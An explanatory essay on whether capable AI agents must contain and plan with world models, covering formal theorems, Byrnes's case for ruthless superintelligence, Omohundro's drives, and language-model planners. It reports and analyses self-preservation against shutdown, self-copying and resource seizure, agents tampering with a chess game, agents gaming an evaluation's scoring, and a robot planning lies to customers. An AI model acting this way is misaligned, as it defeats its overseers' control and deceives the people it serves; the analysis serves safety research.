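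The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each action's outcomes in a given state never changes. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, never chooses at random, and takes a goal as an input, so the same agent can pursue many goals.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance:

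agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes this holds for every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the observer's estimate. The theorem guarantees that

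|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The possible error shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals or fails less often.

### Recovering one probability

Suppose an observer wants to know how often the delivery robot finds the bridge open. The true probability is 80% on each visit, whatever happened on earlier ones. The observer can't look inside the robot, but can give it a goal with two options:

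- turn left first, then visit the bridge ten times and find it open at most k times; or
- turn right first, then visit the bridge ten times and find it open more than k times.

The robot can't affect the bridge, so its best strategy is to choose the more likely option. Its first turn reveals which option that is. The observer then repeats the question with other values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first turn |
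|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Right |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Right |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left when k reaches 8, so the observer estimates the probability as 8/10, or 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 50% might still turn right at 8, because 38% is more than half of 62%. It would have to turn left at 9, so the observer's estimate would be 0.8 or 0.9.

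More attempts give a more precise answer. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, reaching the bridge and finding it in the right condition, and the first turn adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. When the true probability is 0.8, the theorem allows these maximum errors:

| Attempts | Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
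| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Even an agent that often fails must therefore have accurate information about its environment if it can handle deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the allowed error for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003. This is larger than the probability itself, so it may be impossible to tell from the agent's choices whether the event is rare or impossible.

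The goals in the proof are also unusual. A delivery robot doesn't need to be able to decide whether to aim for at most 79 open bridges in 100 visits. A robot could be excellent at every useful task and still do badly on such goals, and then the theorem would guarantee nothing about it.

Richens and colleagues tested agents that break the assumption. They trained the agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals. But with goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 after the shortest training to 0.034 after the longest.

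However, each of these agents learned a model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, using only the agent's choices. It does not show that agents trained without a world model also acquire one.

### Agents that need only the next step

An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need these probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot wants to reach the customer's street with its next action. If turning left works 80% of the time and turning right 60%, it should turn left. It should also turn left if the figures are 8% and 6%. The robot has to know which action is better, but not how likely either is to succeed.

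Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices on next-step goals, even if perfect, put no limits on any individual transition probability. In their proof, every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and the agent's behaviour is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Deeper goals reveal more because repeated attempts let an observer compare an unknown probability with a known fraction, such as eight out of ten.

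A policy for one fixed goal also contains much less information than the theorem requires. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign one action to each state, so a policy of this kind contains at most about 46 bits. This is far too little to specify the results of all 100 combinations of state and action with any precision. The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero or DeepNash, because they were built to win their games, not to pursue whatever goal someone gives them.

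### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options in the bridge test succeeds half the time, so it always does at least half as well as the best choice, yet an observer learns nothing about the bridge from its choices. At failure rates below one half, the error still shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the guarantee is weaker. With 100 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.8, the maximum error is about 0.066, compared with 0.042 for an agent that never chooses at random.

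The extension to hidden states proves less than it seems to. Suppose every street looks identical to the delivery robot, so it never knows where it is. It can still wander at random until it has visited the bridge ten times, because the goal has no time limit. Its only real decision is the first turn, and to make that decision it must know how often the bridge is open. It needs this knowledge because the goal refers to the bridge, even though the robot may achieve the goal without realising it. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent can observe, even an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. The result might also fail if the robot were penalised for taking too long.

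Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. The observer can ask the robot to choose between finding the bridge open several times in a row and finding it blocked once. At the true probability of 0.8, seven open visits in a row have a 21% chance, eight have a 17% chance, and one blocked visit has a 20% chance. A perfect robot will choose seven open visits over one blocked visit, but will choose the blocked visit over eight open ones. From these two choices, the observer can work out that the probability is between about 0.797 and 0.812. With these goals, the maximum error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, instead of 1/√n.

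*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different assumption by requiring good performance only on average over a set of tasks. Nayebi reduces predictions to bets with two possible answers. An agent with low average losses can't often choose the worse side of a bet when the difference matters, so its policy has to distinguish situations where one side is better from those where the other is. When the agent can't see everything, it also needs a memory that works somewhat like a belief model. Ataraxos has a separate network for this, but Nayebi's result doesn't require one.

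### A recoverable model and a model in use

These theorems show that an agent's policy contains information about its environment. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show that the agent plans with a world model. In the bridge test, the observer chooses the questions, finds the point where the robot switches and calculates the probability. An astronomer could similarly estimate the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, though the table doesn't calculate anything.

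Suppose a robot acts from a lookup table copied from a planner. You could recover the planner's world model from the robot's answers, even though the robot itself never searches. For a general agent, such a table would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. A real agent needs a more compact way to choose actions. Predicting what follows from each action is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't rule out other forms of compression.

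Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". The theorem supports this only in the sense that a general agent must somehow acquire the information in a world model. Its designers don't have to build the model in, and model-free training might still be the most efficient way to produce it.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, so the theorem doesn't support the conclusion people often draw from it, that anything able to control a system must be a model of it.

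*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof of this kind as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The paper describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which language-model agents work, either as a separate simulator or as part of the agent. Better simulation may well help these agents, but the proof is weak evidence that they need it. The proof assumes a fully visible, unchanging environment, while these agents often see only part of their environment, which can change over time.

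### Search or imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes gives a different reason to expect planning. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Byrnes asks how an AI could run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones.

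Byrnes thinks only two explanations for an AI's competence work in practice. The first is consequentialism, where the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He associates this with reinforcement learning and model-based planning. The second is imitation, where the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. He argues that large language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, because they first learn to predict text that people wrote.

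Byrnes then argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond human data. Humans invented language, science and industry with the same type of brain they had in the Pleistocene and no outside training data, and he attributes this progress to consequentialism. He expects either that language models will remain imitators and a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence, or that someone will modify language models to use consequentialism fully. He thinks the first is more likely.

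The two explanations may not cover every case. Richens and colleagues mention AI systems that solve prediction problems in areas people can't yet model. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules after learning mainly from experimental data, so it neither imitates people nor pursues goals. But it solves one type of problem, while Byrnes asks about AI that carries out long projects by itself.

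Byrnes also groups reinforcement learning with planning, though DeepNash uses the first without the second. Even if only optimisation by results can go far beyond human data, that optimisation could happen before the agent acts. To show that the agent itself must plan, Byrnes would also need to show that training can't prepare it for what it will face. Barnett and Gillen try to show this with their argument about unforeseen obstacles.

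### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter on the essay objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training. Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 that play down its contribution, but the commenter doubts that these findings will stay relevant for long. If reinforcement learning contributes more than Byrnes thinks, he is wrong about where language models get their abilities. His broader conclusion could still hold, because he already allows that people might reach superintelligence by making language models more consequentialist.

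The commenter also thinks imitation might generalise much further than Byrnes allows. People invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people should be able to invent something comparable. An imitator that can't do this is imitating people poorly, so its failure doesn't show that imitation itself has to fail.

Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, which is then opened to see whether they have built new sciences and technologies. He thinks current language models could not do so. They would need some way to continue learning and to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate. For example, if 95% of the accepted ideas were correct and a new theory depended on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 were correct would be 36%.

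Byrnes claims that any lasting method of selecting ideas must be based on consequentialism. This is too strong for some fields. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can reject false proofs without goals or forecasts, so errors need not accumulate. But Lean can't identify which theorems are worth proving, and most sciences have no equivalent checker. Experiments can also rule out bad ideas, but someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, and predicting the results of different choices would help.

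The two also disagree about whether a model could learn to imitate learning. Byrnes argues that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to an unfamiliar subject. The commenter wonders whether short-term skills and external memory would be enough, since literate adults who forgot everything after an hour might still invent new things by taking careful notes.

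The remaining objection is about what advanced AI will plan for, granting that it will plan. Byrnes expects consequentialist AI to be ruthless by default. In his example, an AI starts with the idea that lying is bad but ends up trying to avoid getting caught instead. The commenter replies that people plan too, and their social instincts restrain them. A planner built on a model that imitates people might keep aims similar to theirs.

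Byrnes answers that over many simulated centuries, whatever process selects new ideas would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people. How quickly this happened would depend on whether that process also favoured human-like aims. The commenter thinks developers could probably build AI that makes progress in the sealed world by combining language models, reinforcement learning and perhaps better memory. But they would probably make it ruthless by accident, the commenter thinks, unless they really knew what they were doing or were extremely lucky.

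## What a narrow world model leaves out

An agent that plans can choose only among the futures its world model can represent. AlphaZero became one of the strongest chess players in history by searching, but its world model contained only the rules of chess. It therefore could never have planned to distract an opponent or get hold of a faster computer, though either might have won it more games.

### The argument from narrowness

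Search compares only futures that the model can generate, reached by actions that the model contains, and scored on features that the model represents. In symbols, with M for the world model:

chosen plan = the plan p in Plans(M) with the highest Σ P(f | s, p) × U(f)

Plans(M) is the set of all sequences of actions defined in M. The sum runs over the futures f that M can generate from the current state s, and the score U(f) can depend only on what M records about each future. A plan outside Plans(M) gets no score, because the search never reaches it.

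AlphaZero searches over legal moves, represents futures as sequences of positions, and scores them by the expected result of the game. It cannot plan to distract its opponent by coughing, because a cough is not a legal move and the opponent's concentration is not part of the position. It also predicts the opponent's replies with its own policy, so its predictions don't account for lapses in concentration. A move might still startle a human opponent into a blunder, but the search does not include that effect in the move's score.

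The delivery robot at the fork has the same limitation. Turning left scores 9.2 and turning right scores 9. The robot could also phone the customer, who would agree to meet it halfway, and that would score 9.8. But the world model has no action for making a call, so the best plan the search can find is to turn left.

An agent can therefore fall short of the best real plan in two ways:

total loss = (best real plan − best plan in the model) + (best plan in the model − chosen plan)

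If the robot runs only ten rollouts and mistakenly turns right, it loses 0.8 points, 0.6 from the missing call and 0.2 from running too few rollouts. A million rollouts would remove only the 0.2. This calculation assumes that the model correctly predicts the outcomes of the plans it does contain, since false predictions are a separate problem.

In chess, more search can correct a shallow evaluation because the rules determine every position a deeper search would reach. But more search over a street map can't reveal that the customer owns a phone, because nothing in the map implies it. Someone has to add that fact to the model, or the agent has to learn it from experience.

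Learning can fill only some of the gaps. A learned model can pick up a new variable if that variable affects something the model is trained to predict. It usually can't add an action, because the designers fix the list of actions in advance, as in MuZero.

### Missing actions, missing variables and short horizons

The telephone call is missing from the robot's list of actions. If it were added, the model would also need a variable for the customer's location and a way to predict how a call affects it. Without these, the model would predict that a call uses up a minute and changes nothing else, so the robot would never make one.

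A missing variable makes different real outcomes look identical. Suppose two roads would get the robot to the customer at almost the same time, but one passes a school just as the children are leaving. If the model has no variable for pedestrians, its predictions for the two trips differ only in arrival time, and the robot will take the school road whenever it is a few seconds faster. Without that variable, the robot can plan neither to endanger the children nor to avoid them. Adding pedestrians to the model would not change the robot's choice if the objective gave them no weight. In that case, the owners would have to change the objective instead of the model.

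A short horizon leaves out whatever happens later. Sometimes the search stops although the model could continue, as AlphaZero's simulations do in the opening, and more search or a good value function can make up for this. In other cases the model itself ends, as AlphaZero's does at checkmate. In a match of several games, a human player may accept a quick draw to save energy, or keep a surprising opening for the last game. AlphaZero can't plan for later games like this, even if it searches every line to the end, because its model doesn't include them.

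### Agents missing from their own models

A model can also leave out the agent that uses it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through a screen, affects it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. Since he isn't in the game, he never has to think about his own brain and can treat himself as an indivisible thing that never changes.

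Emmy, by contrast, is "playing real life". She is part of the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same materials. She is too small to hold an accurate model of the whole world, and she can improve or damage herself.

AlphaZero is in Alexei's position. Its model includes the pieces on the board but not the program, its processors or its power supply, so it contains no future in which someone switches the program off during a game or in which the program runs on better hardware. The delivery robot is in between, because its model includes its location and battery charge but perhaps not its software or stop button.

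Even a very broad world model can leave out the agent that uses it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments can contain it.

Putting an agent into its own model creates new difficulties. To choose by expected score, an agent must predict the outcome of every action, including those it will not take. AlphaZero can do this easily because the rules of chess give the next position for any legal move, whether or not AlphaZero would play it. An agent that can predict its own choices may be unable to predict the outcomes of actions it expects not to take.

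Suppose such an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero. The standard formula for what would follow from taking the $5 is:

P(outcome | takes $5) = P(outcome and takes $5) / P(takes $5)

This is zero divided by zero, which has no value.

An agent that reasons by formal proof can do worse and take the $5. Suppose it looks for proofs about what would happen if it took each bill, and acts on what it finds. If it proved "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0," it would take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10.

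So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, you can prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and more thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the smaller bill.

A little uncertainty about its own behaviour may not help the agent. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to turn out badly because it is malfunctioning in those futures, so it keeps going left even if the right path is better. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random partly fixes this, because the agent can then learn what each action leads to. People easily take the $10, but there is no general theory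 of how an agent inside its own model should reason about actions it won't take.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. He said it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This seems to contradict the argument from narrowness.

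Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, says the robot also needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both. Such systems would also have a reason to spread copies of themselves over a wide area, because losing any one copy would then matter less.

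A robot could plan these things only if its model contained certain actions and facts.

| Behaviour | An action the model would need | A fact the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | Blocking the way to the switch | A robot that is off plays no chess |
| Copying itself | Sending files to other machines | The copy would also play chess |
| Buying chess books | Spending money | Reading improves later play |
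| Getting computing power | Running programs on other machines | A larger search finds better moves |

AlphaZero's model contains nothing from either column. The model in Omohundro's robot evidently contains everything in both, because he was writing about a different kind of system. He defines an artificial intelligence as having goals "which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world" (quoted in Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, 2018). His conclusion is plausible for a robot that plans over the world, but it doesn't follow for a program that plans only over a chessboard, even though both are trying to win at chess.

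Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares later tried to formalize Omohundro's argument. According to a commenter on Shah's post, their theorem assumes that extra resources would let the agent follow a strategy with a strictly higher score. This may be true of AlphaZero's actual situation, since more computing power would help it win. But AlphaZero plans with its model, and the assumption is false there because no strategy in the model uses any resource except the pieces.

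*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes a similar objection. People define the space a chess program searches, and the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. The post concludes that, by definition, more computing power could not make the program start using strategies from outside the space. It accepts that a program with a wider search space could use such strategies. For example, a military drone that can identify and kill combatants could kill its opponent if someone taught it chess.

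This is a sound reply to anyone who expects AlphaZero itself to resist shutdown, but a weaker one to Omohundro, who described a robot whose search space is already wide. Responsible Intelligent Systems also claims that people have defined the search space of every AI built so far. That claim is harder to defend for a system that can run any command on a computer, because its designers can't list what those commands might do.

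### The argument under Shah's post

Shah's post is mainly about theorems that some people took to show that any sufficiently intelligent agent must pursue goals. According to the theorems, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some score. Shah points out that this is true of any behaviour. If whatever the agent does in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a robot that constantly twitches is a perfect maximizer.

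A commenter worried that the twitching robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah replied that motors connected to a random number generator would not, though a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible might. The two robots could twitch identically, but only the second would have a model in which a broken motor leads to fewer twitches, so only the second could plan to protect its motors.

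Another commenter applied this kind of reasoning to Omohundro's robot. Chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found creative plans that people could not, yet nobody had seen one try to shut down other programs on its computer to play better. The commenter wrote that a theory that can't explain this doesn't sound very useful.

One suggestion is that chess programs don't interfere with other programs because they are either not fully goal-directed or limited in their understanding of the world. The argument from narrowness supports the second explanation. A chess program can devote its whole search to winning and still leave other programs alone, because its model contains only a board.

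The same person suggested that the bad behaviour might take longer to appear than anyone had let the programs run. The commenter who had raised the question asked whether this applied to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The answer was probably not, because Deep Blue didn't seem to use learning. With more time, Deep Blue would search the same chess positions more deeply, but a program that learns can also change in response to what happens when it runs.

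### What training can select without a plan

One reply in the thread was that a chess tree search would never hit on shutting down other programs, though a program produced by simulated evolution might learn to. Another commenter then described how AlphaZero could learn to do it. The case is hypothetical, and the commenter did not claim that any chess program had done this. It would happen as follows:

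1. The search tree uses up memory as it grows. If there are 30 moves in each position and every stored position takes 100 bytes, a full tree five moves deep needs about 2.5 gigabytes, and one six moves deep needs about 75.
2. The programmer forgets to limit the tree's size, or sets the wrong kind of limit, such as one on its depth instead of the number of positions.
3. The computer runs out of memory. The operating system shuts down a program to free some, but it may not choose the one that caused the shortage. The commenter had seen this happen on Linux.
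4. The search uses the freed memory to examine more positions, so its evaluations improve and it wins more often.
5. Training reinforces the pattern that led to this, which is to search very widely early in the game until memory runs out, and then to explore more in the rest of the game.

The program would never represent the other programs or predict that they would stop. It would learn only that a certain way of growing the tree leads to better results. The commenter based the story on a reported case in which an evolutionary algorithm playing tic-tac-toe learned to create a board so large that competing programs crashed trying to process it.

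The commenter admitted that AlphaZero's network might not detect the benefit, which could look like random noise in the value estimates. The scenario is more plausible for variants in which the network directly controls how the tree grows. It also requires a program that searches as much as its memory allows, but AlphaZero's training games used a fixed 800 simulations per move, so spare memory would not have given it a larger search.

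The commenter who raised Omohundro's robot replied that the story depends on details of the program and the operating system. A programmer could prevent the outcome by limiting memory use, without any theory of goals, while a mathematical proof about the chess program might not cover how the computer manages memory. This is a good reason to read the code closely, but it also means the programmer has to think of the problem before it arises in training.

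Although the case is hypothetical, it shows that training can select effects that a narrow world model keeps out of the agent's plans. Plans depend on what the model predicts, but training depends on what happens when the program runs, so anything on the real computer that affects the results can influence what the program learns. Natural selection gave squirrels their appetite in the same way, without any forecast.

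Selection also has limits, because it can reinforce an effect only after the effect has occurred. Suppose a scheme takes ten particular steps, a program makes each one by chance 1% of the time, and there is no benefit until the last step. The whole scheme would happen about once in 10^20 attempts, whereas a planner with a suitable model might find it in a single search. Training could more easily produce the memory habit, because a single overly wide search is enough to trigger it. Training can also build up a long sequence if each step brings some benefit of its own.

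Planning and selection can also combine. Suppose the delivery robot learns its value function from real trips, and pedestrians in Mill Lane jump out of the way when it drives fast. Its model has no pedestrians, but its value function comes to assign a high value to entering Mill Lane at high speed, because doing so leads to early deliveries. The search will then choose plans that do this, even though the robot can't represent why they work.

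### Keeping a model narrow on purpose

A narrow model makes an agent less capable and can make it safer for the same reason. Because the robot can't phone customers, it loses 0.6 points on a trip like this one but also can't lie to them.

Suppose the owners add phone calls to the model, along with predictions of how customers respond to different messages. The search now finds the honest call, which scores 9.8. It may also find a call that scores 9.9 by falsely warning customers that the parcel is about to go back to the depot, which brings them out faster. Choosing messages by their predicted effects lets the search choose lies, so the owners now need an objective that penalizes lying.

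Arbital illustrates the advantage of a broad model with a chain of events that starts with a chess move. The move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car that someone drives to the supermarket to buy milk. People can plan the whole chain, but a chess program plans only to the end of the game. Arbital attributes strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant subjects. Leaving a subject out of the model therefore prevents both harmful and useful plans that depend on it.

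Some real tasks need only a narrow model. In a discussion under his post, Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without seeking power or protecting itself. The other participant thought the example was irrelevant. In their view, Google Maps is safe because it works strictly within the model that people gave it, and more ambitious systems can't be limited in this way. They argued that a generally intelligent agent would build its own models from little prior knowledge, and that any sufficiently sophisticated model of the world would imply that resources and survival help with most goals.

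The commenters who discussed chess programs disagreed at first about how easily designers could impose such a limit. One thought it seemed easy to make an agent that optimizes only within the ontology its designers provide, meaning the kinds of things its model represents. A second doubted that specifying an ontology was much easier than specifying the right objective, and knew of no fundamental progress on building, for example, an AI that maximizes the number of diamonds in the physical universe. The first agreed, and said the intuition that it was easy was probably wrong.

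A third commenter replied that chess is different because its designers can write down a complete imaginary universe. This commenter agreed that the approach wouldn't work for diamonds, but thought a similar restriction might work for an AI that improves its own learning methods, since most insights about learning might not require much detail about the AI's particular universe.

The diamond example is difficult because the goal refers to something outside any model the designers can write. If the model represents only what a camera shows, a real diamond and a good photograph of one look identical, so the agent may cover the lens with a photograph. To rule this out, the model has to include the camera, but then the agent can plan about the camera too. The designers might instead define diamonds by their atoms, but a better theory of physics might describe matter in other terms. Demski and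 Garrabrant call it an ontological crisis when an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, uses categories that don't match the real world.

Designers could also give an agent a broad model but only a few actions. This rules out some plans, but a simple action can have far-reaching effects. A robot that can only drive along roads can still avoid the person with the stop button if its model includes that person. An action such as "send a message" can have any effect that a message can have. If the model leaves out the button, the robot can't plan around it, however many actions it has.

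Any agent in the open world will have a model that leaves something out, because the agent is smaller than the world it predicts. The designers of a chess program choose what to omit when they write the rules into it. A model that learns from broad data may acquire variables nobody intended, including some about computers and off switches, so its designers have to test it to find out what it leaves out.

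## Planning over a broad model of the world

AlphaZero could not have planned to tamper with a game of chess, because its model contains only the board and the legal moves. An agent built on a language model can consider actions outside the rules. In a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, some such agents told to beat a chess engine tampered with the game instead of playing it.

To plan something like this, an agent needs at least a rough idea that a computer program runs the game and determines the winner. Language models learn such facts from text, along with others about people, money and other computers, without anyone choosing to include them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by trying to understand how it scored them.

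Neither finding shows that the agents compared futures. An agent might tamper with a game because it predicts that tampering will win and playing fairly will lose, or it might be continuing a pattern from its training text, which includes many stories of people cheating at games.

### Written reasoning and tree search

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may contain a search. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. It might write that the left road is shorter, but the bridge is sometimes blocked, so the robot should go right to be safe. Here the model predicts what could happen on only one road before deciding. If it estimated a score for each road and chose the one with the higher score, the text would contain a small search.

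Tree search is more systematic than written reasoning. AlphaZero gives neglected moves a bonus, so its search eventually returns to them, whereas a language model may never return to an option it dropped. But written reasoning can introduce a new kind of action partway through, such as phoning the customer, while a tree search considers only the actions its program can generate.

The written reasons may also have little effect on the choice. A network could choose the right-hand road before writing any reasoning, then produce reasons for it. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes, much as they tested the Sokoban agent.

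In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used one network for both external and internal planning. In external planning, a separate program runs the search and queries the network. In internal planning, the network writes out the search as text.

The network has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini language models, but Schultz and colleagues trained it only on positions from four board games, including chess. Given a position and a move, it writes the next position, the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each. It therefore serves as world model, policy and value function at once. For chess, it learned its estimates from Stockfish's evaluations, which the researchers converted with this formula:

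chance of winning = 50% + 50% × [2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1]

Here, c is Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of one pawn gives a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns gives 75%.

In the external version, a tree search like AlphaZero's takes every future chess position from the network's predictions and never consults a chess program.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
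|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The ratings with search are rough, because the scale comes from fast games and these versions are too slow to play at that speed. The gain of 286 points is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, probably because this network had already learned from Stockfish's searches.

The network's world model predicted the next position correctly in practically every test on chess puzzles and in 99.6% of tests on randomly generated boards. If it writes something in the wrong format, the search gives that branch the lowest possible value and avoids it. However, this doesn't protect the search from a correctly formatted board with a piece on the wrong square.

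For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues trained the network further on search trees written as text. Each tree lists a few promising moves and continuations with their values, then works back to a choice by minimax. The network learned to write such trees for new positions, and it played better when the researchers asked for larger ones. In one position, it first preferred a move to d6. After writing out its three best lines one step further, it found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

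These written trees are small. The largest in the tests had four moves at each point and was two steps deep, for about 20 future positions, compared with up to 2,000 in the external search. The model still compares moves by their predicted results as it writes, so this is consequentialist planning without a separate search program.

It is still planning over a narrow model, because the network learned nothing except board games and can't hold a conversation.

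### A simulator written by a language model

A general language model has the breadth that this network lacks, but it often plays games badly and attempts illegal moves. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator instead of choosing the moves. Their method has four steps:

1. The language model receives the rules of a game in ordinary language and records of five games.
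2. It writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move and decides when the game is over and who has won.
3. Automatic tests compare the program with the recorded games. The language model sees the errors and revises the program until it passes every test or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. A tree search plans in the finished program, using 1,000 simulations per move.

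The language model uses its broad knowledge to build a narrow world model, and the search then sees only that narrow model.

The researchers tested ten games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. The planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as the same search using the correct rules, so errors in the simulators had little effect on its play.

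Planning in games with hidden information also requires a belief model. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a function that guesses a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. To check a guess, they replayed the history in the simulator to see whether it produced what the player had observed. A guess that passes this check is possible but may still be unlikely. Ataraxos lost much of the benefit of its search when it used a belief model with this weakness.

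The table shows how many times the researchers called the language model to write the simulators and belief models, and how well these did on new games.

| Game | Correct predictions of what happens next | Correct guesses about hidden facts | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 99% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 98% | 100% | 23 |
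| Hand of war (invented) | 98% | 94% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 75% | 54% | 500 |

Gin rummy is well known, yet its simulator was much worse than those for the invented games. Lehrach and colleagues think the cause is its scoring, which takes several interdependent steps. The planner still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at gin rummy, but mainly because Gemini often failed to produce a valid move. A language model can therefore know something about a very wide range of subjects and still predict some of them poorly, and its familiarity with a subject is not a reliable guide to how well it will predict it.

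### Passing the test and losing the game

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on teaching smaller models to write such simulators, notes that tree search can use a simulator immediately, provided that the simulator implements the rules correctly. Developers usually check this on randomly played games, but a planner soon reaches positions that random play rarely does, so these tests can miss errors that affect planning.

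In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak rule to a small board game, so that the number of remaining pieces can settle the result. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. He then compared two planners with the same amount of search, one using the full rules and the other a model without the tiebreak.

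The incomplete model got a perfect score on its test and was right about at least 98% of the positions the search examined. But the few positions it got wrong decided games, so its planner scored only 40.4% against the planner with the full rules, when an even match would have given 49.5%. Aguilar Martín measured this loss with a hand-built copy of the incomplete model, then confirmed the effect with a simulator written by a language model.

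He gives a formula for the expected damage from an untested rule:

danger = cost in play × (1 − r)^N

Here, r is the chance that one random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of random games in the test. The second factor is the chance that no game in the test triggers the rule. For the tiebreak, r is 0.025 and the loss in play is 9.1 percentage points.

| Random games in the test | Chance of missing the rule | Expected loss |
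|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 8.0 points |
| 20 | 60% | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7 points |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.06 points |

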